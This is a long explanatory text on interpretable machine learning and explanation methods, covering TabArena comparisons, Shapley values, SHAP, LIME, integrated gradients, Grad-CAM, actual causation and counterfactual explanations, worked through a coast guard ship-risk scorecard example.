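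The exception is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets kept after a manual check of 1,053. It rates models on the Elo scale from chess. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 1292 and the best neural network scored 1569, so the network should win on about five datasets in six. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14 percent less error than the readable model. If the readable model had an AUC of 0.900, the best method would reach about 0.914.

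Part of the disagreement comes from how much work went into each model. *TabArena*'s top ratings go to models that the researchers tuned extensively and then averaged over many versions. With default settings, the readable model scored 1202 and two popular kinds of boosted trees scored 1206 and 1229, although a third kind reached 1432. A benefits office with one analyst would probably work closer to the default settings. A ranking also ignores the size of each win, so a model can rank low by losing narrowly on most datasets. Even so, *TabArena* rules out the claim that choosing a readable model never reduces performance.

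No readable method is reliably the best either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and learned formulas tended to do best. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most decisions about whether to inspect or admit, no stable ranking emerged, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would do well. The methods that search for very small models also took much longer to train.

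### Images, text and combined sensors

A single pixel means nothing, so a curve for each pixel explains nothing. Whether a photograph shows a fishing boat depends on thousands of pixels jointly, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when such high-order combinations dominate. The Rashomon argument is also weaker for images, because there is little noise in what a photograph contains to make simple and complex models perform equally well. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language for this reason.

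She does not accept that such networks must be wholly opaque. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture, such as a bird's head, throat and feathers, with examples from training and add up the similarities. These classifiers were about as accurate as the black boxes they derive from. People can follow the addition, but an ordinary neural network still computes each similarity. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched their color, shape or lighting.

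Developers can split a tool that combines satellite images, radio signals and ownership records into separate models. One black box could search radar images for a vessel at the place where a transponder went silent, another could classify a radio signal, and a scorecard could combine these findings with the owner's flag. The officer could then see how the scorecard combined the findings and check the first one against the image. This design discards any information that doesn't fit a named finding, such as a faint pattern spread across all the sensors. If such patterns matter, the design will be less accurate than a single network trained on all the data, and developers would have to build both to measure the difference.

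### Is a good test record enough?

The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a treatment shown to work in a good trial deserves more trust than an untested one with a good explanation. On this view, insisting on a readable model when a black box is more accurate could lead to avoidable deaths.

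Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about explained black boxes in a 2021 article, *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A common explanation for an X-ray diagnosis is a map that colors the regions that mattered most. The colored region may contain a patch of fluid, the edge of the heart and an artery, and the map doesn't show which one mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have looked at. Ghassemi and colleagues think such explanations can help developers find faults, but that doctors should rely on thorough testing, including at other hospitals.

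Rudin would agree about the colored maps, but she disagrees with London about what counts as a test. Drug trials give the drug to some patients and not to others and compare the results, so they measure the effect of using it. Developers usually test a model on old records, as in the pneumonia project, which measures only how well it predicts past outcomes. A trial of the neural networks might have exposed the asthma error, but only after some asthmatics had been sent home, and the researchers thought a trial was too risky to start.

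Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that soldiers can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgment and know enough about how a system behaves. In their example, a system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard reviews the video and sees no weapon. The guard can see the mistake without knowing how the system made it. A physician can't check a predicted risk of death in the same way, because nothing the physician can observe at the time shows the right answer. Going without an explanation is easier to defend when the operator can check the output directly and has time to do so.

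*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) suggests that people should treat such systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. It also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A targeting system may find enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them, and a tester who recorded only hits would miss the problem.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, raises the main objection to relying on tested performance. A system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The worry is realistic because models with indistinguishable test scores can process the data in very different ways, as D'Amour describes in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021). Rudin cites an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable"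 printed on the images, which indicates the type of machine that took them. The word could mean something different in another hospital with other machines.

Boothby therefore wants tests to copy the conditions of use, including the sources, kinds and amounts of data and the tasks the system will perform. This standard is hard for armed forces to meet because their opponents deliberately change their behavior. *TabArena* doesn't attempt to meet it, since it includes only datasets where the test cases resemble the training cases. Boothby answers the objection that people are also unreliable and hard to explain by arguing that others can usually identify a person's mistake and learn from it, while an opaque system's mistake may stay unexplained.

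Explanations can also improve testing. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagined testers running a weapon through simulations and seeing which cues it had relied on. This is probably the best argument for an explained black box. Testers have time to compare thousands of explanations and discard the bad ones, which an officer with one explanation and a few minutes cannot do. Developers would have to check that the explanation methods are faithful enough to reveal a wrong cue.

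### Build the readable model first

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organization should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the proposal so that the organization must show that no readable model does as well, which is hard because nobody can try them all. Her milder proposal is that organizations should report how accurate the readable alternatives were. The coast guard could do that as follows.

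1. Decide what the model should predict, and use only inputs that exist when the officer decides. A column that clerks fill in after a boarding has to go, however much it improves the test score.
2. Build readable models of several kinds and have officers read them. An officer may know that transponders often go silent in one strait because reception is bad there. Correct the data and fit the models again. On New York's power grid, Rudin found that the choice of method changed accuracy by at most 1 percent, while corrections prompted by reading the models improved it significantly.
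3. Train the strongest black box available on the corrected data. Test both models on later cases from the waters where officers will use them. Some of these boardings must be random, and not only of ships that the current tool picks.
4. Express the gap in ships, and check whether it could be chance.
5. Decide whether the gap is worth the opacity, and write down the reasons.

To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose officers board 1,000 randomly chosen ships and find contraband on 50. Each model picks the 100 ships it scores highest. The readable model's picks include 30 of the 50 ships carrying contraband and the black box's include 33, which looks like a 10 percent improvement. The black box found seven of these ships that the readable model missed and missed four that the readable model found. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than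 half the time, so the coast guard has no good evidence that the black box is better and should use the readable model.

If a much larger test confirmed that the black box finds three more smugglers in every 50, the decision would depend on what officers lose by using it. With the readable model, an officer can see that a score rests on a three-year-old flag and call off a pointless boarding. Ships in the test were boarded whatever their flags, so the results didn't reflect that benefit. A fair comparison would count the smugglers caught and the boardings wasted when officers work with each model. If the black box still did better, the coast guard could run the readable model alongside it and have officers look more closely at any ship on which the two disagree.

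## Show how much each input counted

If a black box wins the comparison, the officer has no scorecard to read. The usual substitute is an attribution, a set of numbers that divides an output among the inputs to show how much each one counted. Most programs draw it as a bar chart, or as a heat map if the input is an image.

The points beside a line on a scorecard are that fact's weight, and they are the same in every case because the model only adds. The ship tool also multiplies, so a silent transponder adds either 20 or 60 points and has no single weight. In a learned model with thirty yes-or-no inputs, a silent transponder could have a different effect for each of the more than 500 million combinations of the other 29. One bar for the transponder has to summarize all those effects, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

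### Average over every order

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. They join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the total rises when they join. Because that amount depends on who has already joined, each player's share is their average credit over every possible order. To explain a model, developers treat the inputs as the players and the output as the total.

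The ship that scores 80 has two inputs and therefore two orders, starting from the 10 points of a ship with neither sign:

| Order | Transponder adds | Owner's flag adds |
|---|---|---|
| transponder first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 50 (from 30 to 80) |
| flag first | 60 (from 20 to 80) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| average | 40 | 30 |

The transponder gets 40 points and the flag gets 30. Together they make up the 70 points between 10 and 80. For any number of inputs n, the Shapley value of input i is

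φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, that share is one half for each set. The second bracket is the change in the output when i is added to S.

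Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using this rule. They showed that only one explanation that assigns each input a number and adds the numbers up has all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that this uniqueness means little in practice, because developers define v(S) in different ways and get very different results for the same prediction.

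### The baseline can reverse the ranking

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so to compute v(S) the program has to substitute a value for each missing input. It can take the value from a baseline, the reference case with which the attribution compares the case at hand. The calculation above used a ship with neither sign as the baseline, but a coast guard might prefer the average ship.

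Suppose half of all ships have silent transponders and a fifth have flagged owners, independently of each other. The average score is then 10 + 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 26. Ships with silent transponders average 40, and ships with flagged owners average 50. Starting from 26, the silent transponder adds 14 points if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, an average of 22. The flagged owner adds 24 or 40, an average of 32. The flagged owner now has the longer bar, although the model and the ship are the same. This is because silent transponders are more common than flagged owners, so the average score already includes more of their effect.

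Officers may also have a particular ship in mind, as when they remember this one scoring 20 last week. Each comparison produces different bars for the same score of 80:

| Compared with | Its score | Transponder | Owner's flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ship with neither sign | 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| the average ship | 26 | 22 | 32 | 54 |
| the same ship last week, transponder on | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
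| a silent ship with an unflagged owner | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

All four rows are correct, but each answers a different question, so the display has to show its baseline, for instance "54 points above the average ship".

How much each input counts depends on whom the person is compared with. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a neural network's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex counted most. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer counted, his age counted less, and his physical activity counted much more because being active is less common at his age. They suggest grouping people by traits patients can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each patient with their own group.

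Changing the baseline can even reverse the direction of an input's bar. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds up its inputs. An input of 3 gets 3 points against a baseline of zeros, but roughly −2 against random values between 0 and 10, which average about 5.

The operator's question is the best guide to choosing a reference case. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues for this when people have had a bad outcome and want to reverse it, and compares them with similar cases that the model decided the other way. A single reference case is easiest to grasp, but *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use one only when it is informative. A ship with neither sign is a sensible reference. A patient's blood pressure has no equivalent, because it is never absent.

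### SHAP: estimate the values by trying combinations

An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every set of inputs. That means four for the ship tool and more than a billion for a model with thirty inputs. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, mostly uses shortcuts. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, needs only the ability to run the model:

1. The developers choose background data, such as 100 past ships that stand for the average ship.
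2. The program picks a set of inputs to keep. It fills in the others from each background ship in turn, runs the model each time and averages the outputs. This gives an estimate of v(S).
3. It repeats the second step for hundreds or thousands of other sets.
4. It looks for one number per input so that, for each set, the average output plus the numbers of the kept inputs comes as close as possible to the estimate. The match must be exact when the program keeps no inputs and when it keeps all of them. Among the rest, sets with very few or nearly all of the inputs count most.

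For the ship tool, when the only background case is a ship with neither sign, the two numbers must add up to 70. The transponder alone adds 20 points and the flag alone adds 10, which leaves 40. The closest fit splits those 40 points equally, so the transponder again gets 40 and the flag 30.

The developers choose the background data and the number of sets, and both affect how long an explanation takes. With 1,000 sets and 100 background ships, the model runs 100,000 times. At a hundredth of a second per run, one explanation takes almost 17 minutes, but the officer has only five minutes. Cutting either number makes the bars less reliable. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that with small background samples the ranking of inputs changed from one sample to the next, especially in the middle of the list. In a *QuadraSHAP* (2026) experiment with text classifiers,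 Kernel SHAP took 3 to 20 seconds per text with 1,000 samples and still couldn't estimate the individual values accurately. Users may not notice these errors, because the usual estimators don't report how uncertain their results are. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers guaranteed upper and lower limits on the values for neural networks, but takes much longer.

The problem largely disappears for models made of decision trees, including the boosted trees that do well on tables. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced Tree SHAP, which computes exact values by tracking what share of all possible sets of inputs reaches each end point of a tree. The older exact method took a number of steps proportional to M × 2^M, where M is the number of inputs. Tree SHAP replaces that factor with the square of the tree's depth. With thirty inputs and trees six questions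 deep, the factor falls from about 32 billion to 36. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other kinds of model. Linear models are the simplest case, because an input's value is its weight times the difference between the input and its average.

For other black boxes, some methods make better use of each run of the model than Kernel SHAP does. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of inputs to the fit in the fourth step, and its estimates were more accurate than Kernel SHAP's. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new pair of sets by how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty. Choosing pairs this way used to be so slow that it was worthwhile only for models that take very long to run. *ShapleyOG* now beats the best fixed schemes when a run takes a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. That many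 runs still take several minutes, so the officer would get the explanation late unless the coast guard computed it in advance.

### LIME: fit a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. LIME relies on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave much like a weighted sum for cases close to the one being explained. It describes the case as parts that a person would recognize, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It makes thousands of variants by removing parts at random, runs the model on each and counts the variants closest to the original most heavily. Then it fits a weighted sum limited to a few of the parts, and shows each part's weight as a bar.

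The user has to choose the parts, the number of variants, how many bars to show and how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance. The last choice is hard to justify and matters a lot. For the ship that scores 80, suppose LIME draws all four combinations equally often. If all the combinations count the same, the bars are 40 and 30. If a ship that differs in one sign counts a third as much as the original, and one that differs in both counts a ninth as much, the bars are 50 and 40. These add up to 90, although the highest and lowest possible scores are only 70 points apart. If the weights fall off very steeply, the bars approach 60 and 50, the points the ship would lose if each sign alone were absent.

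Lundberg and Lee criticized LIME for setting these weights by rule of thumb, which means the bars may not add up to the output. Kernel SHAP is essentially LIME with weights that ensure the bars add up. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describes both methods as still competitive on tabular data when the model is not tree-based.

In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variants of the input. It took about 10 minutes to explain a prediction by a neural network that classified images.

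LIME's best use is probably still finding faults before anyone relies on a model, as Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated. Their classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. In the training data, 99 percent of the messages that contained "Posting" were about atheism. However, LIME can explain an output only by the parts it divides the input into, such as words or patches of an image. If a classifier labels a photograph "retro" because of its brown tint, no patch will explain the label.

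### Integrated gradients: follow a path from the baseline

A faster method works for neural networks because a computer can calculate their gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input. But a gradient alone can mislead. For example, a risk score might rise from 0 to 1 as a reading goes from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. At a reading of 2, the gradient is zero even though the reading accounts for the entire score.

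The solution of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is to start at a baseline and move to the actual case in a straight line, adding up the gradients on the way. For input i, with value xᵢ in the case and bᵢ in the baseline,

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for i along the path from b to x

The ship tool's formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, although a real transponder is either silent or not. The gradient for G is 20 + 40F, which rises from 20 to 60 as both inputs go from 0 to 1 and averages 40. The gradient for F is 10 + 40G, which averages 30. These averages match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. If a model returns the smaller of two readings, 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the reading of 1, while the Shapley rule credits half to each reading. Sundararajan and colleagues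 consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the exact result, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Each step requires one gradient calculation, however many inputs there are. Users can check the result by adding up the attributions and comparing the sum with the difference between the two outputs. With 20 steps, each taken at the end of its interval, the ship tool gets attributions of 41 and 31, which add up to 72 instead of 70.

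The main choice is again the baseline. In 2017 the usual baseline for images was a black picture. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel gets no credit even if it is part of a black ship. Sarpong and Commey call an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average picture. Others average the result over many baselines. When Chen and colleagues did this with 1,000 random training images, dark pixels received much more credit.

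In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that uses 55 features of a patient's record to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, with the median of 100 random past patients as the baseline. They showed 39 nurses and physicians the inputs with the largest attributions, alongside two other types of explanation, and the attributions improved the clinicians' ratings of their trust and understanding the most. These ratings were opinions about five high-risk cases, so they don't show whether clinicians would catch more wrong predictions.

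### Heat maps on images

The colored X-ray maps that Ghassemi and colleagues criticized are also attributions, with a number for each part of the image. The early version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient for every pixel. It needs only one backward pass through the network, but it ignores the gradient's sign, so a bright pixel could be evidence for or against the label.

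*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that became standard. It uses one of the network's last layers, which holds a stack of small grids that each record where in the image the network detected some pattern. The program calculates how strongly each grid affects the score for a label such as "fishing boat", adds up the grids using those strengths as weights, and sets negative totals to zero. It then stretches the result over the image. The user chooses the label and the layer, and the method takes about as much computation as one extra run of the network.

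In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14. On a satellite image 7 kilometers wide, each cell would be 500 meters wide, so a bright patch could contain several boats. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* notes that Grad-CAM can have trouble with small features, and describes two successors that produce finer maps, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM.

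Sharper maps would not fix two other problems. Because Grad-CAM drops negative values, an officer can't see what counted against the label. And, as with the X-rays, no map shows how the network used a bright area. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same photograph of a dog. Experts also interpret marked areas differently. In a lung cancer study, *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described the areas that a program had marked as relevant, and they agreed on the main finding in only 12 percent of them.

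A map is still useful for ruling things out. If the tool reports a vessel and the bright area covers a cloud, the officer has a good reason to distrust the report. A bright area on the vessel is weaker evidence that the report is right, since the network may have responded to the vessel's wake.

### What an operator can conclude from the bars

Suppose the officer's screen shows a score of 80 and two bars, "silent transponder +40" and "flagged owner +30", with the line "compared with a ship showing neither sign, which scores 10". If the method describes the model correctly, which nobody should take for granted, the officer can conclude that both records raised the score and together account for the 70-point difference, so these are the records to check.

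Subtracting a bar from the score doesn't show what the ship would score without that input, because a bar is an average over several comparisons and removing the input is only one of them. An officer who doubts the owner's flag might take 30 from 80, get 50 and decide that the inspection should go ahead anyway, but the ship would score 30 without the flag. On the chart based on the average ship, taking 22 from 80 leaves 58, which suggests that the silence doesn't matter, although the ship would score only 20 with its transponder on.

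Sometimes the bar even points the wrong way. Lundberg and Lee tested their method, SHAP, with a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom +1, yet without the cough the score would rise from 2 to 5. In this study, people's own answers agreed with SHAP more than with the other methods tested. That supports the idea that the division seems fair to people, but the bars still don't predict how the score would change if a symptom were absent.

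An input's record can be worth checking even when its bar is zero. The flag's bar is zero when the ship is compared with last week's, but there would be no case for an inspection without the flag.

Sarpong and Commey list other misreadings from published research, including the claims that an input caused the prediction and that one input matters more than another in the real world. Both claims are especially risky when inputs tend to occur together. Like the score, the bars don't show whether the flag is out of date.

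Developers can prevent some of these mistakes by changing the display. Compared with a ship that has neither sign, the ship tool's 70 points can be divided into 20 for the transponder alone, 10 for the flag alone and another 40 for having both. A third bar for the combination would show the officer that removing either sign also removes those 40 points. Methods that credit pairs of inputs also exist for larger models, such as Integrated Hessians for neural networks, but thirty inputs have 435 pairs, so the screen could show only those with the largest effects.

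A chart that shows only the top five inputs should also have one bar for all the others combined, or the bars will not add up. Brown and colleagues rescaled their attributions, so that a value of 4.5 meant 4.5 standard deviations above the average across all inputs and times. This makes it easier to rank the inputs, but a clinician can no longer tell how many percentage points of risk each one added.

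Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions, including the exact output explained, the baseline, the number of samples and the method's known weaknesses. An officer needs only the baseline and perhaps a warning. The coast guard should store the other items with each case, along with the random seed, a number that lets a program repeat its random choices. Without the seed, an investigator who reran Kernel SHAP a year later could get slightly different bars from the ones the officer saw.

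## Find out which inputs caused the output

An attribution divides a score among the inputs, but an officer who doubts a record wants to know what the tool would have advised without it. The officer can find out directly by changing the record and running the tool again.

The experiment shows what made the model give this output, but not what makes the predicted thing happen, which for the ship tool is smuggling. If a clerk finds that the flag on the ship that scores 80 is false and deletes it, the score drops to 30, so the flag was a cause of the score. Deleting it doesn't change the cargo, so the flag was not a cause of any smuggling. If the crew had instead thrown its contraband overboard, the ship would still score 80, because the tool has no input for cargo.

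With learned models, it is easy to confuse what caused the output with what causes the outcome in the world, because inputs tend to correlate with the outcome whether or not they cause it. In the pneumonia data, asthma lowered the predicted risk but did not protect patients. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives another example in *Translate the rationale of your system's results*. A model rejects a job candidate because long unemployment is often associated with poor work performance, but this candidate spent those years caring for family full-time. The employment gap caused the rejection but is little evidence of how this person would work. The ICO wants staff to judge such cases individually, using their knowledge of the field and the person, and acknowledges that no simple technical tool can do this for them.

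### What counts as changing an input

The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define causes through interventions. On their approach, X causes Y if changing X on purpose, in the right way, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this approach in detail. A barometer needle drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. A low needle is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to a value, to distinguish this from observing that X has the value. P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is the usual chance of a storm.

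Woodward sets four conditions for changing something "in the right way". For a test of whether the owner's flag affects the score, they amount to this:

1. The tester alone decides the value of the flag.
2. The change can affect the score only through the flag. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they believe in the pill.
3. Nothing that affects the score by another route decides which ships get the change. Comparing ships before and after clerks cleared their flags would break this condition if clerks mostly clear owners who have started to keep their transponders on.
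4. All other causes of the score keep their values.

Software makes these conditions easy to meet. The tester copies the ship's record, sets the flag to 0, leaves everything else unchanged and reruns the model. The tester uses a copy because deleting a flag in the live database might trigger other programs that change other inputs. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on smuggling, which would mean switching off the transponders of randomly chosen ships and then searching their holds.

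### One ship, three cut-offs

For the ship that scores 80, three reruns cover every combination: one without the silence, one without the flag and one without either. Whether the new scores change the advice depends on the cut-off, which is normally 50 points, though a coast guard with more boats might lower it.

| Advice from | Transponder on (20) | Owner unflagged (30) | Neither sign (10) | The advice needs |
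|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | none | none | none | both signs |
| 25 points | none | inspect | none | the silence |
| 15 points | inspect | inspect | none | either sign |

With the cut-off at 25, only the transponder affects the advice. But the chart comparing this ship with the average ship gives the flag 32 points and the transponder's silence 22. These figures are the same at any cut-off, because the chart breaks down the score rather than the advice. An officer who started with the longer bar might spend an hour on the phone to the registry about a flag that could not change the advice.

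At a cut-off of 15, removing either sign alone doesn't change the advice. Neither sign therefore passes the "but-for" test that lawyers commonly use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Yet something in the record clearly produced the advice. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the same puzzle using a forest fire, where an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. If the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause, like the two signs at a cut-off of 50, but if either would have been enough to start the fire, neither is a but-for cause.

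The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl worked out a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of one particular event as opposed to a general rule such as "smoking causes cancer". Their 2001 version applies the but-for test after first changing something else. To test the silence at a cut-off of 15, set the flag to 0. The ship now scores 30 with a silent transponder and 10 without, so the advice depends on the silence, and the silence is a cause. The same reasoning makes the flag a cause too. (The full definition adds a condition meant to stop this freedom from letting in too much.)

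The 2001 definition still counted some irrelevant inputs as causes. Suppose the tool also advises inspecting any ship named in a tip-off, and a silent ship with an unflagged owner is named in one. The tip explains the advice. But if the owner had been flagged and there had been no tip, the silence would have mattered, so the definition counts the silence as a cause. An example with the same structure, about a prisoner's death, led Halpern and Pearl to revise the definition in 2005.

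In 2015 Halpern simplified it. Under his modified definition, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if three things hold:

- The facts and the event both occurred.
- With different values for those facts, the event would not have occurred. The test may hold other variables at the values they actually had, but may not give them new ones.
- No smaller part of the set would do.

At a cut-off of 15, the silence alone does not meet the second condition, because the flag stays at 1 and the ship still scores 20. The flag alone fails in the same way. The two together meet the condition, so the pair is the cause and each sign is part of it. In the tip-off example, the silence is correctly left out of the cause.

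Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and can only show that it is useful. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Which inputs count as causes also depends on how someone describes the situation, as Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations*. If the event to explain is "the ship scored 80" rather than "the tool advised inspection", each sign is a but-for cause whatever the cut-off.

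An interface can avoid most of this argument by showing the results of the reruns instead of naming a cause. At a cut-off of 15, it would show "Either sign alone is enough. The advice changes only if both records are wrong." With thirty yes-or-no inputs, a program can remove each one and each pair in 465 reruns, which takes under five seconds at a hundredth of a second per run. Checking triples adds 4,060 reruns and could still miss a case in which four separate facts would each be enough.

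### When two inputs always agree

Reruns hold every other input fixed, even if the inputs never vary separately in practice. Suppose the coast guard adds a column K, which is 1 if the port authority's watch list names the owner. The formula doesn't use K, but in every past record K equals F. How many points should K get for the ship that scores 80?

A Shapley attribution requires the expected score when only some inputs are known. There are two ways to calculate it. The first uses the correlations in the records. Every ship with K = 1 also has a flagged owner, and these ships average 50 points, so learning that K is 1 raises the expected score from 26 to 50. The second sets K to 1 in the model and keeps the usual distribution of the other inputs. The formula doesn't use K, so the expected score stays at 26.

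| Method | Silent transponder | Owner's flag | Watch list (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows correlations | 24.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| based on interventions | 22 | 32 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 54 points above the average ship. The 14.7 for K is its average contribution over the six orders in which the three inputs can be added. K adds 24 points in the two orders where it comes first, 40 in the one where it comes after the silence but before the flag, and nothing in the three where it comes after the flag.

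Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the second row. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers fed into the model. The numbers cause the output, so measuring each one's effect doesn't require knowing how the real features affect one another. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP to account for correlations between features, but ignored the correlations in practice to simplify the calculation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this shortcut is the right definition, and that researchers who tried to account for the correlations more accurately were making SHAP worse.

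They also tested the two methods on real data. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four measurements at random from a set of smartphone recordings of people moving about and fitted a linear formula to predict one from the other three. The intervention-based values came closer to the usual attribution for a linear formula, which is an input's weight times its distance from its average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who wants an attribution to reflect correlations would reject that standard.

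The intervention-based method also has a drawback. It runs the model on ships that the watch list names but the database doesn't flag, and no such ship has ever existed. The ship tool's formula handles these cases without trouble, but a learned model may behave oddly on combinations of inputs that weren't in its training data, and the bars would then partly reflect that odd behavior.

Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object to intervention-based bars for a different reason. They describe a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, and two days, one in fall and one in winter, when it is 13 degrees Celsius. The bars are identical on both days and assign zero to the season. But 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for fall, and people judge what needs explaining by what is normal. Bars that show only an input's direct effect also leave out root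 causes, such as a genetic marker that affects the output through other measurements.

Their alternative is to set an input and let its real-world consequences follow. Setting the season changes the expected temperature, so the season gets credit for that indirect effect, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Using this method requires knowing which inputs influence which others, and the data alone can't show this. For the ship, if the database takes its flags from the watch list, setting K to 1 also sets F to 1, and the causal bars match the first row of the table. If the port authority copies the database, they match the second. The past records look the same either way, so somebody has to ask the port authority. If the watch list came first, a variant that always counts causes before their effects would give the watch list 29.3 points and the flag none.

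The dispute has continued, and *cc-Shapley (2026)* argues that measuring importance requires causal context. For an officer choosing which record to correct, the intervention-based bars are the better default, because correcting K in the tool's input would not change the score. These bars also show whether the tool uses F or K, which the correlation-based bars do not. A computer learning from these records could have put all the weight on K instead of F, since the two columns are identical. Its scores for past ships and its correlation-based bars would be the same, but correcting the flag would not change the score.

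### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation starts from the output someone wanted and looks for a change that would have produced it, whereas a rerun starts from the change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving one to anyone affected by an automated decision. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because they earn £30,000 and would have agreed if they earned £45,000. The bank can do this without revealing or simplifying its model.

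To find a counterfactual for a case x, a computer looks for a similar case x′ whose output is close to the desired one, y′. It minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes distance from the real case. The program raises λ until the output is close enough. Wachter and colleagues measure distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

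where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far input k typically lies from its middle value. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if the input varies a lot from person to person. Adding up plain differences, without squaring them, favors changing a few inputs and leaving the others alone, which makes the result easier to read.

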